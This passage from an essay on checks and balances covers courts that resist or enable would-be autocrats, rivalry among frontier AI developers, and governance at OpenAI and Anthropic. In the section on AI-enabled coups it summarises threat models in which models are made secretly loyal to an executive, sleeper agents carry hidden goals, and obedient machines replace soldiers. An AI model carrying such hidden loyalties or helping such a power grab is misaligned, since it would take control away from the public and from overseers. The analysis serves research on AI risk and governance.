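A captured court can actively help a ruler undermine democracy. In *Abusive Judicial Review* (2020), the legal scholars David Landau and Rosalind Dixon studied decisions in which judges attack the basic requirements of electoral democracy. They distinguish a weak form, in which judges uphold a ruler's attacks on those requirements, from a strong form, in which judges remove a democratic protection themselves.

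El Salvador is an especially clear case of the strong form. In 2021 allies of President Nayib Bukele in the legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom* explains that the new judges then set aside a constitutional ban on consecutive terms and let him stand for re-election in 2024. Bukele has since been able to change the constitution quickly, lengthening the presidential term to six years and allowing indefinite re-election. Bolivia's constitutional court did something similar for Evo Morales in 2017, a year after voters rejected a change to term limits in a referendum.

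The Salvadoran judgment gave Bukele's opponents, foreign governments and election officials an excuse to accept what would otherwise have been an obvious violation of the constitution. It also meant that Bukele did not have to persuade voters or a supermajority to amend the constitution first.

In June 2017 Poland's captured Tribunal ruled that the method of choosing members of the National Council of the Judiciary was unconstitutional. The Council nominates ordinary judges, and PiS had been looking for a reason to change how its members were chosen. Six months later parliament took over choosing most of them, so the capture of one court helped spread political control to the others.

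Landau and Dixon's term "abusive judicial review" is useful only if it is limited to decisions that damage elections, opposition or other basic conditions of democratic competition, and whose legal reasoning is too weak to explain the result. A government that loses an important case can always accuse the judges of abusing their power, as Orbán's and Trump's supporters have. Under this test, a conservative ruling on abortion is not abusive, however much its opponents dislike it, but a ruling that abolishes a clear term limit probably is.

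### The United States: tariffs without Congress

The American constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. In February 2025 Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. In April he extended them to nearly every country, at rates of at least 10 per cent.

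Investors reacted first, selling shares and government bonds heavily, and on 9 April Trump suspended the higher rates on most countries for 90 days. This social check worked only in part, because the 10 per cent tariff stayed and higher rates returned for many countries in August, once markets were calm.

In October 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. Republican leaders in the House had blocked its members from voting on the question. Even if the House had agreed, Trump could have vetoed the measure, and neither chamber was near the two-thirds needed to override him. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling had made it harder for Congress to restrain him. Congress had originally given itself the power to end an emergency without the president's signature, but it dropped that provision after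 the Court ruled that similar ones were unconstitutional.

A wine importer, two makers of educational toys, several other small companies and 12 states, all with much less power than Congress, challenged the tariffs in court. Most large importers stayed out of the early cases, perhaps because they wanted exemptions from the administration. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees, including two whom Trump had appointed.

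Trump denounced the justices but ended the tariffs, and customs officers stopped collecting them on 24 February. In March the federal trade court ordered the government to refund importers, who had paid well over $100 billion. Customs officers work for the president, so in principle he could have told them to keep collecting. But he would have lost more than he gained, because every importer would have had a claim to a refund, and lenders and trading partners would have had to guess which American laws still applied.

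On the day of the ruling he also announced a substitute, a 10 per cent tariff under a 1974 trade law that allows up to 15 per cent, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Obeying the Court therefore restricted him less than it seemed to, but he did lose the power to set any rate, on any country, for as long as he liked. The ruling returned some control over tariffs to Congress and forced him to use laws that have time limits or require investigations first.

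This case is the best evidence of the four that a court can add to what rivals do. Investors had accepted a milder version of the policy, the president's party would not stop him, and the opposition lacked the votes. The case is weaker evidence about attempts to stay in power, because a president has less at stake in a tariff than in keeping his office. The same Court has also widened presidential power. In 2024 it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and in 2025 it limited individual judges' ability to block a federal policy nationwide.

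### Comparing the four

| Country | Strength of rivals | Independence of the court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024–26 | Strong: opposition majority in the Assembly, crowds, dissent in the president's party | High | Legislators ended martial law in about six hours; the court removed the president four months later |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Weak until shortly before 2026 | Mostly lost by 2013 | Fidesz held power for 16 years, then lost an election; the winner is remaking the court |
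| Poland, 2015–26 | Strong: large opposition parties, cities, private media, pressure from the EU | Lost by the end of 2016 | PiS lost its majority in 2023; the dispute over the Tribunal continues |
| United States, 2025–26 | Mixed: a passive Congress, but active states, companies and investors | High on this issue | The Court ended the emergency tariffs; the president replaced some of them |

Poland got rid of a leader who had overreached even though it had no independent constitutional court, which suggests that such a court isn't necessary. Hungary's experience suggests that having one isn't enough either, since its judges ruled against the government several times and lost their powers as a result. Dahl would have expected both outcomes. The American case fits his theory less well, because justices from the president's own coalition blocked one of the president's main policies while that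 coalition held Congress. However, Dahl had expected the Court to do better against the executive than against a statute.

None of the four countries had both weak rivals and a court that stayed independent, the combination that would best show what a court can do alone. Colombia comes closer. In February 2010 its Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, although he was very popular and his allies in Congress had approved it. Uribe obeyed the ruling. *Courts against backsliding* (Gamboa, García-Holgado and González-Ocantos, 2024) includes Colombia, Argentina and Mexico among the countries where high courts successfully pushed back. *Overruling the Executive* (Garcia-Holgado, 2025) describes how judges can use judicial review to block leaders who try to concentrate power by legal means. But both works set out to explain successes,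 so their examples can't show how often courts succeed.

The same difficulty applies to the four countries here. These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they leave out plans that leaders dropped for fear of the courts. The countries also differ in ways that have nothing to do with courts. Hungary and Poland depended on EU money, Yoon tried to seize in one night the kind of power Orbán gained over several years, and Trump's tariffs did not threaten anyone's right to vote. With so few countries and so many differences, comparing them cannot separate the effect of an independent court from the effect of strong rivals, especially when strong rivals help keep courts independent.

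## Whether competing AI developers check one another

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard to build the most capable AI models. But in Dahl's theory, competition restrains powerful groups only if each group has resources the others don't control and a reason to oppose them. Each group's leaders must also depend on other people's support, and no group can be strong enough to defeat all the others combined. Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than others.

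### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

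Individual models now lose the lead quickly, but a company can still hold it for half a year. Epoch counted changes in the leading model, not the leading company, so the 17 changes that The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes as the lead changing hands include a company overtaking itself. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's own o1, so the company led for 194 days. It led again for at least 119 days from June 2025. Epoch also counted any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error.

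The race remained close in late 2026. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* later reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 to Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

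Which developer leads also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9 per cent to 51.4 on a test of business workflows, but lost by 61.2 to 69.9 on a coding test. Dahl similarly found that which interest groups had the most influence in New Haven depended on the issue.

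Other developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of these were on average four months behind the frontier, or six months on a stricter test of whether they had caught up. The average from 2023 to October 2025 was three months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and the leading companies don't release all their best models. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the gap in hacking ability is six to seven months.

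A model four months behind the leaders can still restrain them if customers find it good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an industry newsletter by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), argues that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. People who have downloaded a model can also keep using it if its developer goes bankrupt or turns against them.

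The concentration of AI development in the United States weakens this picture of many independent centres. Every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. American developers may restrain one another, but they are poorly placed to restrain the US government, which can regulate all of them.

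### What rivals can do

Rivals restrain a developer most directly by taking its customers, so no developer can overcharge for long in a competitive market. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Fable 5.2, less than it charged for the previous version. In the same period, Meta released a model for simple, repetitive work at $0.10 per million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

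Competition gives developers less reason to fix faults that customers can't see. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that in early testing Fable 5.2 unnecessarily blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor. Customers soon notice when a model refuses a harmless request, but they can't easily tell whether the remaining blocks stop dangerous ones, so a developer gains less by making those blocks more effective.

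A developer's staff can also leave to join or start a rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Because researchers are scarce and can leave, executives have a reason to listen to them. This pressure protects people outside the company only when the researchers care about what happens to those people.

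A company can test a rival's products and publicise their faults. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. But neither had a right to inspect the other's data centres, training methods or unreleased models, where a company's leaders could most easily hide an abuse. Rivals also have little reason to expose a practice they share. Cigarette companies, for example, jointly disputed the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

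Developers and their leaders oppose one another in politics too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns against many such candidates. This rivalry resembles what Madison hoped for, with one person's ambition counteracting another's, and makes it harder for one company to write the rules unopposed. But it doesn't help positions that no AI company or investor wants to fund.

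That leaves much of the public with no developer to defend their interests. When a landlord uses an AI system to reject tenants, only the landlord is the developer's customer. A competitor would gain by offering the landlord a cheaper system, even if it was no fairer to tenants.

Competition can make it harder for a developer to resist a government. In February 2026, the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so the department may not have gotten everything Anthropic had refused. Still, a government with several suppliers can punish one that objects, whatever the objection.

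### Shared owners, suppliers and testers

AI developers depend heavily on the same few companies, some of which are also their competitors. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and sells Fable 5.2 through its cloud service. Amazon and Microsoft also sell Fable 5.2 through their cloud services. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, and the next month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

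These ties give a company a financial reason not to damage its rival. They also give it a way to harm it, because a developer that loses its cloud provider may be unable to serve its customers. Google and Anthropic are therefore less independent of each other than a list of competitors suggests.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Broadcom produces Google's AI chips, while most other developers rely mainly on Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced chips for both Broadcom and Nvidia. An earthquake, a blockade or a government order that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt all the leading developers at once.

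A chip supplier could in principle restrain a developer that abused its power, but it would have to give up a valuable customer, and people would then depend on the supplier's judgment. A government or owner that controlled the supplier could also pressure every developer that needed its chips.

Developers also share outside testers. Hindustan Times lists three that examined Fable 5.2 before its release: the British government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The institute and METR have tested OpenAI's models too.

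Sharing a tester makes it easier to compare companies, but one mistake can then affect all of them. Suppose three developers' models have the same dangerous flaw, and any tester has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. If each developer uses a different tester and the testers' errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.8 per cent. If all three developers rely on one tester that uses the same method each time, the chance is 20 per cent. Different testers often learn the same methods and miss the same flaws, so the benefit of having several is smaller than this calculation suggests.

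### How a lead of months could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a small lead over other AI developers may matter far more later than it does today. She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI systems become able to do AI research as well as people, they could help build better systems, which would speed up research again. The leader would then make far more progress in each month of its lead.

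Cotra thinks people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. If one company's systems became vastly better than everyone else's, no other company's systems could provide that protection. The police and the army might have to buy their defences from the same company they needed protection from. The company could also keep its best systems for itself and use them to develop weapons.

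The same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability when AI progress speeds up. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent pace for the length of task that AI systems can complete. A company with a four-month lead is one doubling ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster and the lead stays at four months, the company is ten doublings ahead.

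| Speed of progress | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead | Leader's advantage with a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Twice as fast | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| Three times as fast | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| Ten times as fast | 1,024 times | 16 times |

A system that completes tasks 1,024 times as long doesn't give its owner 1,024 times as much power, because armies and factories also need materials and energy. The four-month lead might also change. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, copy published methods or train their models on the leader's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The leader can slow them down by keeping its best models private. Business Today reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation.

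### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

AI already speeds up AI research. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. The estimate covers work with an unreleased Anthropic model, so public rankings may not show how far ahead the company is.

A speed-up of this size doesn't establish that the process can sustain itself, because research problems may get harder as the easy ones run out. If each doubling of capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If the first takes four months, ten take about 23 months, compared with 40 at a steady pace. If research instead becomes 1.3 times as fast and the work grows 1.5 times, each doubling takes longer than the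 last, and ten take about 83 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, so a single estimate such as METR's isn't enough to distinguish them, but a series of estimates might be.

The other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the recent trend predicted, as it would if progress were accelerating, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks from its staff's work and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. That matters because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, so a company with ten times as many researchers but the same chips would not progress ten times as fast.

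Nobody has yet shown a self-sustaining acceleration, so Cotra's scenario remains a forecast. It is still a serious problem for anyone relying on rivalry to keep AI companies in check. Dahl's groups could see a competitor growing stronger and combine against it. AI companies might have only a few months to do so, and they might not know they needed to if the leader kept its best model private. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, but she notes that a third party would have to check that they complied.

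### Leaders who no longer need other people

The most far-reaching threat to social checks would be AI that replaced the people who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Many South Korean soldiers hesitated to enforce martial law in 2024, but machines that obeyed only the president would not have hesitated.

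Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. In one, a leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. For example, a president might insist during a military crisis that new robots follow the commander-in-chief, without anyone settling what they should do if his orders are illegal.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive might tell his company's AI researchers, by then mostly AI systems, to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, some of which might eventually control weapons or government offices. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that behave well until a certain signal triggers a hidden goal. Nobody has shown that such a loyalty could survive the testing an army would presumably do, or last through several generations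 of models.

A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than any human at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They might not need to defeat a whole army to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

This argument is right that rulers need other people's cooperation and that a handful of companies control the most capable AI. The rest of it depends on forecasts that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, that robots will be able to replace soldiers and manual workers, that governments will deploy these systems widely, and that a small group will be able to control them. In April 2025 Forethought said that this required AI far more advanced than existing systems, and that many researchers thought such AI plausible within five or ten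 years.

Those forecasts are very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047, but gave the same chance for all human *occupations* only by 2116, although the questions were similar. Robots are improving, and PYMNTS reports that one Google system sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. But soldiers have to do much more than sort parts, often against active opposition.

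The argument doesn't require complete automation, however. If a president needs the cooperation of 5,000 people instead of 500,000, he can choose them more carefully and pay them better, and fewer people have the chance to refuse.

Competition among AI developers may not prevent a coup. Forethought considers a coup much more likely if only one company or government project is at the frontier, but still a serious risk if several are. Rivalry could speed up the loss of social checks, because armies that fear falling behind may automate before they have adequate safeguards.

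Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument to the economy. He thinks elites have accepted democracy and public education partly because they needed other people's work, and that capable AI and robots could end that need. He calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome) and says it does not depend on how well the leading AI companies can keep out competitors. Ten companies selling cheap robots could deprive workers of the power to strike as thoroughly as one company could. Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool for keeping the industry from becoming too concentrated, but it would not by itself restore workers' bargaining power.

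80,000 Hours raises a similar concern about governments. Healthy, educated citizens pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so governments have selfish reasons to look after them. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose some of those reasons. Elections would continue, but events might move too fast for a vote every few years to have much effect. The organisation also thinks power could stay dispersed, for example if many people had access to capable models, if cheaper ways of building them emerged, or if an acceleration soon slowed down.

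If AI did end rulers' dependence on other people, courts would be weaker too, because they depend on the same people to get their rulings obeyed. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about both formal and social checks.

### The costs of rivalry

Keeping several companies equally capable would reduce the danger that one dominates, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. For example, a developer with a seven-week lead could run a thorough six-week safety test and still release its model first. If its lead shrank to two weeks, a competitor would release first while it ran the same test.

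The companies might all be better off if they slowed down together, but each may keep going because it fears that the others will. A promise to slow down is hard to trust when the companies can't inspect one another, since a data centre running a forbidden experiment may look much like one serving customers. An agreement would need an outside inspector whom all of them accepted.

Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to delay new models could be an honest safety measure, a way to protect profits, or both. Hostility between rivals makes them less likely to collude against the public, but it also makes it harder for them to agree on ways to protect the public.

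Open-weight developers complicate any slowdown. If the leading companies paused for six months and open-weight developers kept up their pace, those who had been four months behind would end up two months ahead. That probably overstates the problem, since followers who learn from the leaders' models and methods would slow down too. Still, having many developers protects people from domination by one company but makes coordinated caution harder, because more developers have to join an agreement for it to work.

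Spreading powerful AI widely also lets more people misuse it. In a controlled test, Epoch researchers had GLM 5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their most capable hacking models to approved customers. This keeps the models from many criminals, but it also lets two companies decide who has the strongest tools for attack and defence.

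Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and rejects the view held by some people that a government or one careful company should control the most advanced AI. He accepts that the risks of advanced AI are real, but points out that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spying, to justify taking away freedoms that people later wished they had kept. He also concedes that making AI more capable takes ever more computing power, which favours the few who can pay for it.

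Whether several AI developers are safer than one depends partly on which danger is greater. Several are safer if the main danger is that someone seizes power, but each additional developer is another chance for someone to carelessly build a system nobody can control. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6 per cent with three developers and 18 per cent with ten. Competition may raise the risk further by making developers hurry.

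### Professions, insurers and buyers

Restraint can also come from organisations that use AI or oversee its use. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues for relying more on professional bodies, universities, insurers and large buyers. The institute calls this *countervailing power*, the term Galbraith used for markets.

The essay draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that in the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource also governed it, and they learned whether the rules were working by using it. These communities also tended to have several overlapping ways to monitor and enforce the rules, so that one failure didn't ruin the system. By the same reasoning, cancer doctors are well placed to set rules for AI in cancer treatment, because they see where it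 fails.

A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members judge unsafe. A malpractice insurer could charge more to doctors who ignore professional standards, and a hospital could refuse to buy a system that doesn't meet those standards. The licensing body's refusal is a formal check if the law gives it that power. The insurer's premium is mostly a social check, because the insurer risks its own money and can act without a special law.

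Organisations that buy from AI developers can provide some of the checks that rivalry between developers does not. A hospital network can demand test results that an individual patient could never get, and the developer is more likely to comply if the network can switch to a competitor. Competition therefore helps customers restrain developers, provided the customers want what the public needs.

Competing AI developers may not check one another. Radiologists might call an AI system unsafe because it threatens their jobs, and a hospital might accept a mediocre one because it saves money. Insurers are good at pricing frequent accidents because they have plenty of data, but much worse at pricing a rare catastrophe that could bankrupt them. It helps that these organisations have different interests, since a tool's makers would have to satisfy several of them. But this could also delay a useful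 treatment until the most cautious organisation accepts it.

The Cosmos Institute concedes that no amount of this pressure can remove the concentration of power among the companies that build frontier models. It also thinks some government coordination is needed to protect the most capable models from theft and to set limits on dangerous capabilities. Doctors, insurers and buyers can influence AI that a developer wants to sell to them or their clients, but they have little influence over a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

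## Checks inside AI developers

When a developer keeps a model for its own use, the people best placed to prevent an abuse are inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expects the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and suggests that some may never be released. An *internal check* is a limit on a developer's leaders that operates inside the company, such as a board, a trust or a rule about who may use a model. Its value depends on who holds it, what they can block, and whether the leaders it restrains can remove it.

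### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had strong formal powers to check the company's leadership. The organisation began as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it created a profit-making arm in 2019, the nonprofit's directors kept control. They had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not remove them. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

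On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered both men jobs running a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

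The directors' decision failed without a court overturning it. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, although it did not think Altman's conduct had required his removal. The directors lost because the company depended on employees who could take their skills elsewhere, and Microsoft could supply the salaries and computing power. This strongly supports Dahl's view that a formal power fails without social support.

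But the directors also used their power badly. They gave employees almost no explanation, so anyone who might have cared about Altman's candour had little evidence to judge it by. A court's published reasons can help people act together, and the board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had published its evidence. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

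Competition between AI companies weakened OpenAI's board. Competition for researchers usually gives employees some power over executives, but in this case it gave Altman power over the board, because Microsoft was ready to hire him and nearly everyone who worked for him. If the directors had held out, they might have destroyed OpenAI while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

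In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) treats the episode as a failure of the nonprofit board model. He reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the year after the old board did. OpenAI has since converted its business into a public benefit corporation, despite opposition that included court challenges.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

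Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that it strikes this balance.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees whose rules keep them from having any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that has no economic value but lets it elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and third as time passed or the company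 raised more money. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four.

That majority could vote to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust can't dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They receive advance notice of certain major board actions, but to stop an abuse they would have to learn of it, then either persuade their directors to act or replace those directors. This could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it is much less useful if an executive misuses a powerful model over a weekend.

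Even a vacant board seat can weaken the trust. One of the trust's four seats was empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a guide on the LessWrong forum (loops, 2026). That left three trust directors and three others, and the company's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie.

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic divides votes among five classes of shares, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed with regulators before the sale.

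| Class | Main holders | What the holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of board seats |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the remaining board seats |
| E | Other employees | A few specified matters |
| A | Public investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
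| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred stock, which venture investors usually buy, elected a third. The founders' share now decides all three seats. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that public investors cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

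To use this power, a majority of the seven founders must agree on how the share votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Without a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. This gives Anthropic some protection, which many technology companies lack, against a single dominant founder. But the founders have worked closely together for years, so they are not competing centres of power in Dahl's sense.

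The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but it also removes a group that could have objected if the founders abused their position. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its rules, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee.

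The trust kept its seats, and its power is due to grow. When most of the co-founders have left, their special share will disappear, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. By October the trust had elected three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. They don't owe their seats to Amodei, which helps, but neither made his career in AI research.

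The rules for changing the trust are harder to establish, because its agreement is not public. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. But Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. On thezvi's reading of the listing documents, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

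A coalition made up roughly of founders and employees defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, a similar coalition could win by voting. This makes a repeat of OpenAI's chaotic weekend less likely, but it also means the trust has the most power when founders and employees disagree. If they united behind a chief executive whom the trust wanted to remove, the trust would probably lose.

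The directors also have to run a company with very large bills. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay for a pause of several months. A pause of several years could ruin the company unless suppliers agreed to new terms, and having trustees without a financial interest doesn't remove that risk.

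### Safety teams with protection from removal

Under OpenAI's rules in October 2024, the board relied on the chief executive's appointees for evidence it might need to overrule him. The company's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to the company's leaders and the board. As Caputo explains, the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. The members rotated every year, and the rules did not protect them from removal.

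Caputo borrows a remedy from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on government securities. An AI company could similarly require its board to approve appointments to its safety group, protect the group's members from dismissal, and set aside funding for them that does not depend on the company's growth. The members could then report bad news without risking their jobs.

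Such a group would slow some decisions and take money from products that might help people. American courts have become less willing to accept agencies that the president can't control, partly on these grounds. Caputo thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting in an AI company because pursuing profit can conflict with the public good. He also thinks internal protections cannot replace regulation. The group's independence would be only as secure as the board that guaranteed it, and OpenAI's board lasted five days after it challenged the chief executive.

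### Separating builders, approvers and auditors

Madison objected when one department exercised the whole power of another. *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) raises a similar concern about an algorithm that sets its own rules, carries them out and judges whether the results are acceptable. The same problem arises when one executive controls the people who build a model, those who approve its use and those who audit it.

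Forethought recommends that separate teams control different stages of development, and that several people review all the code. It wants human teams to keep these roles even after AI can do the work, because otherwise one person could direct the whole process. Stix and colleagues propose a board and a team to supervise how a company uses its own models and enforce rules on who may use the most advanced systems and for what purpose. People who need wider access would get it. The proposal draws on industries that handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, where organisations commonly limit internal access.

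Dividing a task among several people helps only if they are independent. Suppose an abuse needs the cooperation of a builder, an approver and an auditor, and one in ten candidates for each job would go along with it. If the jobs are filled at random, the probability that all three cooperate is one in 1,000. If the chief executive appoints all three and can tell who will cooperate, the probability is close to one. Who makes the appointments can matter more than how many people have to agree, as it did with Hungary's constitutional judges.

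### What employees can refuse to do

Employees with no formal power can still restrain executives by refusing orders, resigning or telling outsiders what is happening. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year, according to thezvi. Executives can easily dismiss one objector, but losing a few hundred researchers at once would be very expensive.

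Anthropic's Class E shares turn a little of employees' influence into a formal check. Thezvi reports that employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up some of their gain from a higher share price, though they may still admire the founders or want the company to win.

In July 2026, AI company staff addressed the speed of development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. thezvi thinks the listing documents make clear that it will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

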